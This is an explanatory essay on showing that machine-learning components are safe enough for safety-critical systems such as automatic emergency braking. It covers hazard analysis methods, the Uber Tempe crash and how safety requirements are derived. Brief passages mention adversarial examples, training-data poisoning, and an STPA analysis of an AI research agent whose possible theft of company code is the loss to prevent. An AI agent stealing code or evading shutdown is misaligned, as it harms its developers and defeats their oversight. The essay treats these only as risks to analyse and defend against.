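# Showing that machine learning is safe enough for safety-critical systems, and the warning from computer security

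## Safety, reliability and security, and what changes when a component is learned

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury, or grave damage to property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, radiation therapy machines and the shutdown systems of nuclear reactors. Engineers have learned to make some of these systems very safe. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, puts the fatality risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

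Engineers reached that level with components that one person had specified in writing and another could check. They now also want to use learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These are usually neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match a set of examples reasonably well. Neural networks can find pedestrians in camera images and signs of disease in scans, which nobody knows how to do well with hand-written rules. The open question is how to show that a system with a learned component is safe enough.

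### A car that brakes for pedestrians

One example is a city car with automatic emergency braking that works at speeds up to 50 km/h. A camera behind the windscreen takes 30 pictures a second. For each picture, a neural network outputs a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a pedestrian. Hand-written software tracks the boxes from picture to picture, works out whether any box is in the car's path, and commands full braking if one is and the driver has not braked.

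At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres a second. Suppose the brakes take hold 0.3 seconds after a pedestrian comes into view. If the car then slows by 8 metres per second every second on dry asphalt, it travels about 16 metres in total before stopping. On a wet road, where it slows by only 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 23. The car is imaginary, and all figures for it, here and later, are illustrative.

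### Hazard, risk and reliability

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions in the system's surroundings. The car in the braking example is in a hazardous state when it is heading for a pedestrian, is near the last point at which it could stop, and is not braking. Harm follows only if the pedestrian does not jump clear and the driver does not react. Braking hard when the road ahead is clear is also a hazard, because another vehicle may be close behind.

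Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown and an ordinary car crash can be compared on the same scale. The National Academies committee, adapting an international guide for writers of standards, calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. For example, people accept more risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft carrying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted more than either. Nancy Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), defines safety more strictly, as the absence of accidents. Her definition is cleaner, but an engineer arguing that a system is safe *enough* needs the committee's, because almost any car will eventually hurt somebody and so fail to meet Leveson's.

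Reliability is the probability that a component does what is required of it for a given time or number of uses. A system can be unsafe even when all its parts are highly reliable. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost during its descent. Its landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was expected, but the onboard software was written to treat such signals as a sign of touchdown. It shut off the descent engines, and the spacecraft fell to the surface. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have helped. Leveson told MIT News that such accidents are increasingly common because nobody can exhaustively test a system that contains a lot of software.

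The braking car could also cause an accident with every part working as required. Suppose the network must report every pedestrian within half a second, and it always does. The car travels 7 metres in that half second and another 12 while braking, so it hits someone who steps out 18 metres ahead.

Unreliable things can also be safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may delay trains every week and never hurt anyone. Leveson gives the example of human operators, who have prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was wrong for the circumstances, whereas at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, following the instructions helped cause the accident. Safety requirements can even conflict with one another. Train doors must stay shut when the train is away from a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency. In the braking car, the conflict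 is over where to set the score at which the software brakes. If engineers lower it, the car brakes for more pedestrians but also stops more often for shadows.

### Security adds an opponent

NIST, the US standards institute, defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage. One of its glossary definitions of *security* is "protection against intentional subversion or forced failure". Security differs from safety in that it concerns intentional harm. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed on a 2014 Jeep Cherokee that a remote attacker could shut off the engine and disable the brakes, as SecurityWeek reported. They got in through the radio, using a flaw that US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability*, a US government advisory, attributes to a missing authorization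 check. Fortune (2015) relayed an account of how commands passed from the entertainment system to the steering, brakes and transmission.

Nothing in those cars had worn out, and a Jeep that nobody attacked was as safe after the discovery as before it. But in its recall notice, *Radio Security Vulnerability*, FCA described a defect "which relates to motor vehicle safety". Two years later, Fortune (2017) reported that a manufacturer had recalled 465,000 pacemakers because hackers could have reprogrammed them. The fix was a software update that took about three minutes.

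Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a vulnerability as a fault inside the system that lets a fault from outside do harm. Reliability figures are a poor guide to vulnerabilities because they are usually based on the assumption that failures happen by chance. An attacker can deliberately and repeatedly produce a combination of inputs that would occur by chance once in a million years.

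### How engineers assess a conventional system

The established procedure is the functional safety assessment, which the National Academies committee sets out in eight steps. For the braking car, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Hazard analysis: engineers identify the hazards, such as a missed pedestrian or needless braking, and what could cause each.
2. Risk assessment: they estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each hazard is, and rank the hazards accordingly.
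3. Mitigation development: they devise safeguards, perhaps a radar beside the camera or a cap on speed.
4. Safety requirements specification: they write down what the system, its hardware and its software must do, with figures for performance and reliability and a test for each safeguard.
5. Design and development: they build the car's braking system to meet those requirements.
6. Verification and validation: they check the result by testing, by analysis of models of the system, and with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its use.
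7. Maintenance and monitoring: they watch the cars in service for anomalies and wear, and update them.
8. Certification and documentation: they record the process and every later change, and obtain whatever approval the law demands.

Verification checks that a system or component meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that those requirements are the right ones for the intended use. If the specification requires a car to detect people who are walking, verification can confirm that it does, but only validation will reveal that the specification omits people in wheelchairs. Engineers often draw the whole process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side, implementation at the bottom, and the checks going up the right. The aim is to catch errors early, because errors found late cost far more to fix.

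All of this holds only within an operational domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the braking car, that might be city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lamps, in dry weather or rain but not in fog or snow. Ideally, the car would detect that it had left the domain and switch the function off with a warning. But it would probably detect fog using the camera and another learned component, and the committee points out that this check also makes errors.

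### What a learned component changes

In a conventional design, every component has a written specification. Nobody can write a complete one for the pedestrian detector, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers instead have a large set of pictures in which people have drawn boxes around pedestrians, and the National Academies committee accepts that a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. Such a specification always has gaps, and it is wrong wherever an annotator overlooked a pedestrian. Between the examples, safety depends on assuming that the component behaves smoothly, so that an input between two training pictures gets a response between their labels. Some learning methods have trouble meeting this assumption.

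This also makes it less clear what counts as a failure. Leveson defines a component failure as not meeting requirements, so a component with no stated or assumed requirements cannot fail. Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets a specification that described its function badly. By their definition, the lander's software did fail, and a detector fails when it reproduces an annotator's mistake. Their definition seems more useful for learned components, but engineers who use it need a standard of correctness besides the training data.

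Trained networks normally make errors. Training reduces the total of a network's mistakes on the examples, but that total rarely reaches zero, and even zero would guarantee nothing about new pictures. To show the distance from safety practice, the National Academies committee compares 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of one in a billion (10⁻⁹), which it describes as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The ImageNet error rate, three in a hundred, is 30 million times that baseline.

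The comparison is loose, because the 97.0 per cent, which comes from a 2019 paper, counts single photographs, whereas safety engineers often count failures per hour of operation. The braking car takes 30 pictures a second, and it can fail to detect a pedestrian in one of them without missing the pedestrian altogether. If its network missed a given pedestrian in 3 per cent of pictures, independently each time, the chance of six misses in a row would be 0.03⁶, or about 0.7 in a billion, which is already better than the baseline. But the misses are not independent, because a person in a dark coat against a dark wall is about as hard to detect in the sixth picture as in the first.

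Where the errors fall matters more than the average error rate. Training tends to put them in the wrong place, because a network can lower its average error by doing well on common cases at the expense of rare ones. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich says that machine learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

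When ordinary software misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the wrong output to a line of code and correct it. A network's parameters produce each output jointly, so there is no such line to find, and the committee considers it impossible at present to find errors or gaps by inspecting the parameters. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, a mistake it learned from its training photographs rather than one caused by a bug in the code. Engineers can look for such shortcuts by changing the backgrounds of test pictures and seeing whether the answers change, but this finds only the shortcuts they think to test for.

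Engineers usually fix a learned component's errors by adding examples and training it again. If a car's automatic braking system misses people on electric scooters, for example, they might retrain the network with several thousand pictures of scooter riders. Training adjusts parameters that all the outputs share, so the response can also change for pictures with no scooter in them, and the new version may miss a wheelchair user whom the old one detected. Engineers therefore have to check more than the behaviour they meant to change. Dietterich asks for processes to "retrain and revalidate" whenever a system meets something new, which will keep happening on public roads because new kinds of vehicle keep appearing.

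Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise without anyone intending it, when the training data leave out part of the operational domain, when they come from a simulator, or when cases that were rare in training become common, as when a hospital for military veterans installs an imaging system trained at a university hospital. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a learned component produce the wrong output. The National Academies committee reproduces a photograph of a school bus that AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, classified correctly until a faint pattern was added, when it classified the bus as an "ostrich". The two pictures look the same to people. The alteration works because a picture has so many pixels that tiny changes to each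 add up to a large change overall. Stickers on real objects can have a similar effect, so someone could attack the braking car without touching its electronics.

### The National Academies' verdict

George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the committee, and the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for its work. The study describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024 and covers only physical harm, in systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. The National Academies left security and the role of the human operator to other studies, although the committee discusses adversarial examples.

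Its Finding 1-1 is that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and must reconcile them. Pappas told Frueh, for example, that safety engineers restrict the domain until they can reach the performance they need, while machine learning researchers try to build a model that works everywhere.

The National Academies committee concludes in Finding 3-8 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because their statistical assumptions give too little weight to rare events and because nobody can guarantee that they will work equally well in all the conditions they may encounter. The committee bases this mainly on reasoning about how training works and uses few measurements of systems in service. This makes the finding less precise than one would like, but also slower to go out of date, since a better average score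 would not by itself show that the finding no longer holds.

The committee is less clear about what should be done. In Finding 3-8 it calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operational domain. Elsewhere it says that learned components will never be perfect, and that engineers must reach the required failure rate through the design of the whole system, with other sensors, fault detection and more cautious behaviour when the network's uncertainty is high. The two demands are compatible if the component's own verified failure rate can be higher than one in a billion. A detector that finds 98 pedestrians in 100 in every part of its domain, including at dusk and in rain, may be more useful to the braking car's designers than one that averages 99.5 but does badly at dusk, because they know how much the rest of the car must compensate for.

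## How hazard analysis finds what can go wrong

Designers can only compensate for problems they have thought of. Hazard analysis identifies those problems, ideally on paper before anyone builds anything. Engineers have four main methods: failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees, HAZOP and STPA. STPA is the newest, and the others have been around for decades, as Teikari notes in a review of all four for nuclear plant control systems.

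### From parts to effects, and from accidents to causes

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes down the parts list, asks how each part could fail, and works out what that failure would do to the whole system. In the braking car, the camera cable could come loose, or mud could cover the lens. Either way, the network finds no pedestrians and the car does not brake for them. The software can detect a loose cable at once because the pictures stop, but a camera with a muddy lens keeps sending pictures of what looks like an empty street.

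Teams often rank the failures by a risk priority number. As Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues explain in *The ML FMEA*, the team rates how severe each failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings. On scales from 1 to 10, the muddy lens might score 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 and the loose cable 9 × 2 × 1 = 18. This ranking can mislead, because a failure that kills people (10) but is rare (2) and easy to detect (2) scores 40, less than the 64 for a nuisance that rates 4 on every scale. FMEA also takes the parts one at a time, so it can miss harm that needs two failures at once.

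A fault tree runs in the opposite direction. The analysts pick one accident and ask what could bring it about, then what could bring about each of those causes, until they reach events for which they have figures. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

Suppose the accident is that the braking car hits a pedestrian who stepped out early enough for it to stop. For that to happen, the automatic braking must fail AND the driver must not brake in time. The automatic braking fails if mud blocks the lens (say in 0.0001 of such encounters) OR the network misses the pedestrian for too long (0.01) OR the brakes do not respond (0.00001). If drivers fail to brake in time in 0.05 of encounters, the sum is:

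- Automatic braking fails: 0.0001 + 0.01 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.0101
- Accident: 0.0101 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005, or about one encounter in 2,000

Nearly all the risk here comes from the network, so spending money on better brakes would do little to reduce it. This would have been harder to see with FMEA.

Multiplying the two failure rates is valid only if the network and the driver fail independently. They probably do not, because both are more likely to miss pedestrians at dusk. Suppose a tenth of encounters happen at dusk, when the network misses 5.5 per cent of pedestrians and drivers miss 23 per cent. At other times, the network misses 0.5 per cent and drivers miss 3 per cent. The averages are still 1 and 5 per cent, but the accident now happens in about one encounter in 700.

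*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a real case. A manufacturer of aircraft batteries calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for carrying smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the smoke system's valves. On a fault tree, the battery and the smoke system would look like two separate failures that both had to happen.

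### Guide words

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability analysis, comes from the chemical industry. It starts from the intended behaviour of the system and looks for departures from it. Qi, Conmy and colleagues, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe the procedure. A team of specialists divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and applies a fixed set of short guide words to what happens at each node. For every deviation that makes sense, the team looks for causes, consequences and remedies. One node in the braking car is the flow of boxes from the network to the tracking software:

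| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box around a pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| More | Extra boxes around shadows | The car brakes on a clear road and the van behind hits it |
| Late | Boxes arrive half a second after the picture | The car starts braking 7 metres too far on |
| Part of | The box covers only a person's head and shoulders, above a parked car | The software misjudges the distance |
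| Other than | The box is around a reflection in a shop window | The software tracks a person who is somewhere else |

Anybody would think of "no", but the guide words also prompt the team to consider "late" and "other than", which can occur even when every part is working properly. The hazards the team finds with each word depend on what its members know. Someone who has never tested a camera on a shopping street may overlook the reflection.

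### Accidents with nothing broken

FMEA and fault trees look mainly for failures. Nancy Leveson objects that some accidents involve no failure, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander illustrates. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Reverse thrust slows a plane on the runway but is dangerous in the air, so the airliner's software blocked it until switches registered weight on the wheels. The plane touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches did not activate. The pilots expected reverse thrust and called for high engine power. The engines pushed the plane forwards, and it ran into a highway embankment.

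Leveson and Thomas argue that engineers can analyse a system's parts separately and combine the results only if each part behaves in the system as it does alone, and if there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions. They accept that older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions. They argue that systems full of software do not, and that accidents in these systems increasingly come from interactions between parts that each work correctly.

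This criticism of FMEA seems right. It applies less to HAZOP, which Leveson and Thomas put in the same group, because a team that applied the guide words "late" or "no" to the weight signal might well have found the Tupolev's problem. Fault trees can also include design errors, but only if somebody has already thought of them, and the method doesn't prompt anyone to do so.

### STPA step by step

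System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's four-step alternative, treats safety as a control problem. People and software issue commands that should keep the system out of hazardous states, and analysts look for ways those commands could fail to do so.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the braking car, the losses might be death or injury and damage to vehicles. One hazard is that the car is too close to a person to stop or steer clear. Another is that it slows abruptly with a vehicle close behind. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and not naming the system's components in it, because "brake failure", for example, is a cause of a hazard. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the car must keep far enough from people to stop".

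Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. In the braking car's diagram, the driver is at the top, the braking software is in the middle and the brakes are at the bottom. Commands go down, such as the driver pressing the pedal or the software ordering full braking. Feedback comes up, such as the car's speed and the network's boxes. Each controller has a process model, which is its current information about what it controls. For the software, that includes where the pedestrians are and whether the driver is braking. A fuller diagram would put the manufacturer, which sends out software updates, above the driver.

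The analysts then take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four possibilities, here for the order to brake fully:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|
| Not giving the command | The software does not order braking when a pedestrian is in the path and the driver has not braked |
| Giving it | The software orders braking on a clear road with a van close behind |
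| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software orders braking when the car no longer has room to stop |
| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | The software releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards the pedestrian |

Every entry should state the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because no designer would include a command that was always unsafe. In the handbook's main example, an aircraft's automatic braking is correct on landing, but the same command during a normal take-off could send the plane off the runway.

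Finally, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about, or how a safe command could go unexecuted. For example, the braking software might release the brakes too soon because, at two metres, a pedestrian's coat fills the picture. The network learned from whole figures, so it stops reporting a box, and after a few pictures the software deletes the track. To prevent this, the analysts require the brakes to stay on until the car is stationary. In another scenario, the software orders braking correctly, but the startled driver presses the accelerator and the car treats this as an instruction to override the brakes. The driver is also a controller, and may come to look up less often because the car has always braked by itself.

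STPA does not give probabilities for the hazards it identifies. That is awkward for an engineer who has to choose between a radar and a better camera, and for anyone who must meet a numerical target. Leveson and Thomas argue that probabilities make sense only for events that happen at random, and that software errors and human decisions do not. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, adds that expert judgement may be the best option available where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

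The reply works better for hand-written software than for a trained network. A network's misses are not random either, but they are common enough to be counted in a sample of road pictures. That count can be used to estimate how often the network will miss, as long as the sample resembles the roads where the car will drive. So a project can reasonably use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to estimate the likelihood of those for which it has figures.

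### Adapting the methods to machine learning

In a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers identify how each part can fail, which is hard to do for a neural network that nobody has fully specified. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, instead examine how the network's output can contribute to a hazardous state of the system. They sort such outputs by whether the developers had reason to expect that kind of performance and whether the output was accurate, meaning within set bounds of the right answer. Safety has a separate threshold, so an output can be accurate and still unsafe.

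| Hazard contribution mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A lane-keeping network correctly locates lane markings that roadworks have made obsolete, and the car follows them into the next lane |
| Expected with error | The network places a lane boundary farther away than it is, and the car drifts across it |
| Unexpected and accurate | A drone's collision-avoidance network banks left, which earned it rewards in training, when the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right |
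| Unexpected with error | The braking car's network gives no box for a person in a carnival costume unlike anything in its training or test pictures |

The lane and drone examples come from Smith and colleagues. The accurate modes are the useful part of the scheme, because an engineer who looks only at error rates will miss them, and improving accuracy will not fix them. Somebody has to notice that the network is computing something other than what the system needs. The unexpected modes are harder to use, since nobody can list unexpected outputs in advance. Smith and colleagues accept that developers will have to rely more on detecting these in operation and on safeguards elsewhere in the system.

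Other adaptations look at how the network was developed. Qi and colleagues apply HAZOP to an underwater vehicle that finds its own dock, at three levels: the vehicle, the development of its network, and the inside of the network. At the vehicle level, "no action" leads to an erratic path. One cause is a camera that delivers no data, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound. At the development level, the guide words need new meanings, so "less" refers to too little data instead of too little of a chemical. The team traced low accuracy to causes such as labelling mistakes, and added deliberate attacks to the analysis, such as planting false examples in the training data.

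Schmitt and colleagues, several of whom work at the self-driving vehicle company Torc Robotics, do much the same with FMEA. They divide the making of a network into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and list ways each can go wrong. For example, if data is requested too late, the network may be trained on pictures from the wrong season. A pedestrian detector trained only on summer pictures would then be used on the road in winter without having been trained on people in heavy coats. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine learning specialists already know most of the remedies but tend to apply them after a model has performed badly, and their template is a way to apply them beforehand. It can identify a bad process, but a network made by a good process will still make errors, and the template can't predict which ones.

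Mylius applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the loss to prevent is the theft of the company's code. Mylius started from a published outline of a safety argument for such a system and found possible causes of the theft that the outline had not spelled out. Some were technical, such as a buggy safeguard with no check that it had worked. Others were organisational, such as commercial pressure that could delay a shutdown, or security staff who might lack the authority to insist on one.

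These causes are plausible, and a study of the model alone would miss the organisational ones. But the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so adding to it was not a hard test of STPA. Mylius does not claim that STPA was the only way to find these causes, and recommends trying it on a real system with information from the system's developers.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own experimental driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A human operator sat behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report of the US National Transportation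 Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
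| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong labels mattered because the system was designed to ignore an object's earlier positions when predicting its path if the object's classification had just changed. It also treated objects labelled "other" as stationary. As a result, it handled someone walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, few of which it expected to move. The NTSB also found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

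An FMEA of the classifier could have exposed this if the team had listed "label changes from one moment to the next" as a failure and traced its effect on the path prediction. A HAZOP of the data passing from the classifier to the path predictor would have been a more natural way to find it, since the guide word "part of" leads fairly directly to an object that arrives without its history. A fault tree might easily have stopped at "system fails to detect pedestrian", but the system did detect the pedestrian.

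The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car had about 22 metres left but needed about 27 to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed. The system then did nothing for one second. Uber had programmed this pause, called action suppression, because it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was meant to give the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. If a crash was still unavoidable after the pause, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h).

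Nothing here had failed, so FMEA would have had no entry for the one-second pause. In STPA, analysts ask what happens if the braking command comes late or not at all, which would have made the pause hard to overlook. But the pause was itself a safeguard against needless braking, so the analysts would have had to weigh that hazard against the hazard of braking late, as the braking car's designers must when they choose the score at which it brakes.

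Avoiding the crash now depended on the operator, who had looked down towards a phone about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The operator had looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. But it also called such distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, and blamed Uber for not guarding against it. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one.

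An analyst using STPA includes the operator in the control structure and looks for reasons that person might not brake. One obvious candidate is that nothing has happened on the last 73 trips. A fault tree would have shown how few things had to go wrong together. A second operator would have added another input to the AND gate, and so would the Volvo's own emergency braking. That braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems used the same radar frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and with perfect sensors. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

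The Uber crash is a poor test of these methods, because any of them looks good when the analyst already knows what went wrong. Uber's self-driving unit also had no formal safety plan, as Fortune reported, and the NTSB found its risk assessment inadequate. The crash does show that the questions Uber missed were ordinary ones. Afterwards Uber made the system keep an object's history when its label changed, let it brake hard to reduce the force of a crash, and left Volvo's automatic braking on.

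### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found everything the older methods found, plus many more scenarios, and took much less time and money. They are promoting their own method, so it helps to look at who else has tried it.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2016) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees on train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, with 21 students as participants. It found no statistically significant difference in how applicable or understandable the techniques were. STPA covered more of the software safety requirements, but beginners took longer to carry it out. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018) similarly suggests that STPA with a security extension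 could help analysts find more hazards than a failure-mode method, but could take more time.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports the largest exercise with professionals, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored. About 20 FAA specialists, with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies, learned STPA and applied it to real aircraft systems. They found flaws that professional teams had missed with standard methods. On each survey question, more than two-thirds of participants agreed, and all said that STPA adds something to current practice.

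This is decent evidence that the method finds real problems, but weaker evidence that it outperforms older methods. The exercise used systems in which service had already revealed problems that the standard analysis missed, so it could hardly have shown the older methods doing better. Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, led the exercise. He also co-wrote a Google study, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found a set of defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

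On balance, STPA probably finds more, particularly where software and people interact. The claim that it is also cheaper does not fit the student experiment or the boat study, and it fits poorly with Thomas and Van Houdt's advice that a team needs a facilitator, typically one with years of experience leading STPA projects. That advice also suggests that results depend a good deal on who does the analysis. A longer list is better only if the extra entries matter, which a count does not show.

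### No list is known to be complete

All four methods share a more basic weakness, which is that they cannot show that the team's description of the system is complete. An analyst can show that the team considered every part in an FMEA, every guide word at every node in a HAZOP, or every command in an STPA, which is more than an unstructured discussion among experts can offer. But this only shows that the team covered its own description, and there is no list of everything the description should include.

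Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the state's ferries carried the cars with their engines off, the device disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An STPA of the device would have examined the command "disable the car" in every context the analysts could think of, so it would have found the problem only if one of them had considered that a ferry might carry the car.

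Teams can at least estimate how many scenarios they have missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the braking car separately. One finds 40 scenarios, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team therefore found 60 per cent of the first team's scenarios. If it also found 60 per cent of all scenarios, the total is 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain. But this estimate assumes that every scenario is equally easy to find. Some are hard for everyone to imagine, so the true total is above 50, and these are the scenarios the teams most need to know about.

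Each retraining of a learned component can introduce gaps, so the hazard analysis has to continue for as long as the system is in use. Engineers add new entries to a hazard log, which later supports the safety case.

The gaps are worse for causes than for hazards. A short list of hazards for the whole car can be nearly complete because each entry is so broad. "Too close to a person to stop" covers a muddy lens, a carnival costume and causes that nobody has imagined. The list of causes will always be incomplete, which is a good reason to set some requirements on the hazard itself. One example is a limit on how fast the car may drive when it cannot see far ahead, which can protect people even when no analyst listed the cause.

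## Turning a safety goal into a requirement on a learned component

A speed limit for poor visibility protects people from causes of harm that nobody listed, but the network's developers still need a numerical target. Engineers set one by deciding how much harm they will accept from the whole car, then working down to the network.

Suppose the makers of the braking car decide that it may fail to brake for a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours of driving. The car needs its automatic braking only in a conflict, when a pedestrian is in its path and the driver has not braked. If a conflict occurs once every 1,000 hours, there are 10,000 conflicts in 10 million hours, so the automatic braking may fail in at most 1 conflict in 10,000.

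This limit covers every cause of failure. In the fault tree for this car, mud blocked the lens in 1 encounter in 10,000. That would use up the whole limit and leave no room for network errors. The network in that tree missed a pedestrian for too long in 1 encounter in 100, which alone is 100 times the limit. The limit also depends on an assumed conflict rate. If drivers come to rely on the system and look up less, conflicts might occur every 200 hours, and the limit would tighten to 1 in 50,000.

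In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that safety arguments for self-driving cars tend to skip this derivation. One argument they cite gives, as examples, a limit of 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that a detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of images, but no reasoning to connect the two. Their method multiplies three probabilities: that a dangerous situation arises, that the detector then makes a harmful series of errors, and that the series ends in a crash.

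Salay and colleagues tried the method on a real lidar detector in a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software lost the vehicle after nine missed frames in a row, and five more frames without braking could cause a crash, so a crash needed at least 14 misses. The detector missed the vehicle in about 5 per cent of frames. Assuming the misses were independent, they calculated that a harmful series of misses would occur in at most about 1 approach in 10,000.

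That would just meet the requirement for the braking car. But Salay and colleagues cautiously assumed a stopped vehicle at every intersection, which means 80 encounters an hour at the speeds and distances they used. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 encounters would then allow a crash every 125 hours. Judging a failure rate per encounter therefore requires an estimate of how many encounters there will be.

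### Why accuracy per picture does not answer the requirement

Suppose tests show that the braking car's network misses pedestrians in 1 per cent of pictures. Suppose also that the car stops in time if the network finds the pedestrian in at least one of the last five pictures before braking must begin. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in all five is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, a million times better than the target. If a network with the same accuracy per picture misses a given pedestrian in either all five pictures or none, the chance is 1 in 100, a hundred times worse than the target.

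Real networks fall somewhere between. If *q* is the chance that the network misses a pedestrian whom it missed in the previous picture, the chance of five misses is 0.01 × *q*⁴:

| Chance that one miss follows another | Chance of five misses | Meets 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 1 in 10 billion | Yes |
| 30% | 1 in 12,000 | Barely |
| 50% | 1 in 1,600 | No |
| 90% | 1 in 150 | No |
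| 100% | 1 in 100 | No |

Everything depends on the left-hand column, and an accuracy score contains no information about it.

There is good reason to expect high values there. Motro and Ghosh argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) that detections close together in time are highly correlated, because what makes an object hard to detect usually lasts. In one of their examples, a lidar detector lost a car for three steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surfaces absorbed the laser light. Tracking software that assumed independent misses at a rate of 5 per cent would have calculated an 11 per cent chance that the car was still there. Allowing for persistence raised that to 87.5 per cent. A false assumption of independence can therefore cause errors in the car's tracking software as well as in the safety calculation.

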